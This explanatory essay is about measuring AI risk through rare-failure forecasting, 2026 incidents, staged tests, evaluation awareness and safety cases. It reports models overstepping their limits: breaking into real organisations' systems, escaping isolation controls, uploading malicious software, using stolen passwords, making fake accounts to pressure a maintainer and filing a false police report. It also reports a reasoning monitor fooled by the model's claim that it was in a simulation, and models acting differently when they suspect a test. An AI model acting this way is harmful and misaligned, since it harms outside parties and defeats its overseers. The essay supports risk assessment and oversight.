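Nobody can credibly say that a large language model contains no fault, because people keep finding prompts that make these models misbehave. An expert might defend a weaker claim, such as a 90% probability that a model fails in fewer than 1 in 10 million tasks. About 830,000 tasks without a failure would then be enough for 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in a million, instead of the 3 million that the rule of three requires, though the expert would still have to justify the 90%.

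### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Testers can also look for signs of a failure before it happens. Suppose 1 prompt in 100,000 makes a chatbot give dangerous instructions half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts will probably include no such prompt, but it may include others that have a small chance of producing such instructions.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses these smaller risks by estimating, for each test prompt, the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This method can measure very small values of p because a language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it might produce. Multiplying the probabilities of the pieces in a particular harmful answer gives the chance of that answer, even if the model never produces it in the test.

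The researchers convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and study the highest scores. Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of unusually large values, suggests how the share of prompts above a given score should shrink as the score rises. In the tail, the logarithm of that share falls roughly along a straight line. Extending the line gives the highest p to expect among n prompts:

−ln(highest p) ≈ C × n^(−k)

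The test results determine C and k. In this invented example, testers have measured the first two rows and forecast the rest.

| Number of prompts | Highest chance of the behaviour on any one prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 1 million | 1 in 60 |

The forecast is that a million users will include someone whose prompt has a 1-in-60 chance of producing a harmful answer. A tester who saw no failures in 1,000 answers might miss that risk and think the model safe. The researchers report that their forecasts predicted several kinds of bad behaviour, including help with making dangerous chemicals, at up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested.

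The method assumes that the tail keeps its shape, but this assumption failed for many places when McKinnon and Simpson tested it on simulated heatwaves. The method also assumes that future prompts will resemble the test prompts, but an attacker deliberately searches for unusual ones. Its developers acknowledge that they did not add uncertainty estimates or check the fit separately for each forecast. They suggest tracking the highest p during real use, which would show whether a model was getting close to a failure and reduce the dependence on test prompts.

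### What the 2026 incidents completed

Nuclear regulators learn about meltdowns by scoring precursors, which are lesser events that could have led to one. AI developers had several incidents in 2026 that might count as precursors. In the most serious one, AI models attacked real targets during tests of their hacking skills.

| Where | How the models reached the internet | What they did |
|---|---|---|
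| Anthropic (four incidents) | Testers left a connection open by mistake | Broke into real organisations' systems |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Testers had allowed access | Tried to plant malicious code in a software project |
| OpenAI | The models got past controls meant to isolate them | Broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, another AI company |

The incident that most concerned Anthropic involved Claude Mythos 5. The model's task was to find a hidden piece of data in what the prompt described as a simulated network without internet access. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had given the model access to the real internet. Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public site from which programmers install code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used passwords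 leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

In the British incident, Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). OpenAI's models went furthest in escaping containment. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face.

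Smaller incidents happened outside hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that ran commands on a server through a software flaw, got around paywalls and submitted forms on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. One of the forms was the false police report mentioned in the San Francisco complaint. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and rated these cases much less severe than the break-ins.

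To cause a catastrophe of the kind alleged in the San Francisco lawsuit, an AI system would probably have to pursue a goal beyond its assigned task, hide what it was doing, keep going when people tried to stop it, and do harm on a vast scale. Anthropic found no goals beyond the task, no coordination between models and no attempts to evade oversight in its own four incidents. The models did complete some steps that would come earlier in such a catastrophe, including breaking into outside systems and using stolen passwords to go further.

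The records provide less evidence about safeguards, because testers had switched many of them off to measure the models' full abilities. Anthropic later checked whether its safeguards would have stopped its three main incidents, and found that the filters on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked all three. Another set, which blocks dangerous actions by its coding agents, would have blocked two. A third safeguard, a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 attack. It classified the attack as harmless because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation.

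That is a common-cause failure, like two generators stopping because of bad fuel. The same faulty reasoning let the attack go ahead and defeated a safeguard against it.

### What number follows

To score a precursor, an analyst needs to know the chance that the remaining safeguards fail. Nuclear engineers have long records for pumps and generators, but Anthropic had only three incidents. A filter that blocks three attacks out of three could still miss as many as 63% of such attacks, at 95% confidence, so nobody can give these incidents a useful conditional probability of catastrophe.

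They do give frequencies for less severe failures, but the frequencies depend on the reference class.

| Runs counted | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's widest search of transcripts | 7 in 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
| Hacking tests in Anthropic's first search | 6 in 141,000 | 1 in 23,500 |
| UK AISI's tests of Mythos 5 with internet access | 9 in 43 | 1 in 5 |
| Mythos 5 in Anthropic's simulated version of its incident | Not given | About 4 in 5 |

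The British figure comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) and covers actions of varying severity, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Still, a company could describe serious break-ins as a 1-in-69-million event, and a critic could say the model attacks outsiders a fifth of the time. The right class depends on the question. The hacking tests are relevant to someone using an AI agent to test a network's defences, but not to someone using a chatbot to plan meals.

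Unlike nuclear engineers, AI researchers can replay an accident. They restart the model many times from partway through the transcript and count how often it goes on to do harm. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an unreleased research model realised that its target was real and stopped. In most replays it continued, so the good outcome had been partly luck. When Anthropic edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. With enough replays, a developer could measure the chance that one step of an accident leads to the next.

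In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, "very low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its rating to "low" in August, citing the recent incidents. Anthropic's tests before release had not shown that Mythos 5 would behave this badly.

### What a staged test can show

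Researchers also invent scenarios to test whether a model will do something harmful. In earlier experiments at Anthropic, models from several developers took harmful actions in scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. The usual objection is that such tests show only that a behaviour is possible. Researchers often adjust a scenario until the model misbehaves, so the rate they report applies only to that scenario.

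The objection is correct about frequency because a staged test, like a storyline study of a storm, estimates only the chance of harm once the situation has arisen. If a model does harm in 80% of tests but the situation arises in only 1 in 10 million real tasks, the risk per task is 1 in 12.5 million. A model that handles a billion tasks a year would still do harm about 80 times a year. Developers could check records of real use to estimate how often the situation arises.

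Staged tests can also show that an AI model is capable of causing a type of harm. This is similar to general causation in a chemical lawsuit, where the claimant must first show that the chemical can cause the type of injury at issue. Anyone whose safety argument depends on a model never attacking outsiders now has to explain why the attacks in the tests would not happen elsewhere.

### When a model recognises the test

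A test is a sample of real behaviour only if the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested, and the evidence that models do this is getting weaker. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

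Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests, but recognises 96% of them as tests and would behave well whenever it did. Only the other 40 are evidence of how it acts unobserved, so the 95% upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 7%.

This is a worst case, because a model can suspect a test without changing its behaviour. The most important thing to measure is therefore how much the suspicion changes what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic has published how often Mythos 5.2 recognised tests but very little about how this changed its actions. In 43% of the transcripts from one audit, Anthropic's analysis linked the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice. Readers can't tell from this figure whether the awareness made the model safer or more dangerous.

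A model that suspects it is being tested might behave well to pass, or might do something harmful because it believes no real person will suffer. The second possibility gives developers an excuse to dismiss bad results. It is also why Anthropic is cautious about its own replays, in which the newer models caused harm only after writing that their surroundings were simulated.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating such results as important evidence of misalignment anyway. In the paper's replications of the British incident, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. The model also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be hurt. A written belief that "this is only a test" is therefore a poor reason to ignore an attack, although the replications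 cannot show how often attacks would happen in normal use.

### Safety cases

In a safety case, a developer sets out a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This puts the burden of proof on the developer. A regulator that requires a safety case can refuse permission because the argument is weak, whereas the *Benzene* ruling required a US regulator to show that a risk was significant. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

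In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing certain kinds of advanced training. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

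Anthropic publishes similar arguments. Its April report divides the risk into the chance that a model attempts something harmful and the chance that the attempt succeeds. One of the eight main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, is that severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the details of the actual training, and tests of the finished models. Anthropic concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" from each line of evidence on its own.

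Four moderately strong lines of evidence can together make a strong case if they are independent. Suppose the chance of hidden misalignment starts at 50%, and each line alone would lower it to 25%. All four would lower it to about 1.2% if they were independent, but the chance could remain close to 25% if they all depended on the same assumption. The evidence from experience with earlier models and from tests of new ones depends on the assumption that Anthropic would notice misbehaviour. Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that models may be better at hiding misbehaviour than the company believes.

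Words like "unlikely" also make the conclusion hard to check. Two readers could accept every claim in the report and still have estimates of the total risk that differ tenfold. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complains that Anthropic concedes several objections without changing its conclusions. A number would make that easier to detect, because readers could ask how much each concession had raised it. But nobody has the data for a precise number, and a false one would be worse than "unlikely". A range that states the most important assumption behind each end would be more useful than either.

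The other doubt is about who checks the argument. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although it had a recently completed safety case. The official inquiry found that the people preparing the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, and had treated the case as paperwork to confirm this.

AI companies have begun to let outsiders examine their safety claims, incidents and models. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* alongside a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR grades claims in a later Anthropic report separately for rigour, for the information provided and for whether its reviewers agree. METR is also investigating Anthropic's four break-ins, with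 access to transcripts and employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which METR and three other organisations examine its models from inside the company, under rules about conflicts of interest and publication.

These reviewers can find mistakes that the developers missed, but the developers invited them and set the terms of access. DuPont agreed in advance to accept the C8 Science Panel's findings, but no AI company has yet agreed in advance to let an outside reviewer's findings decide whether it may train or release a model.
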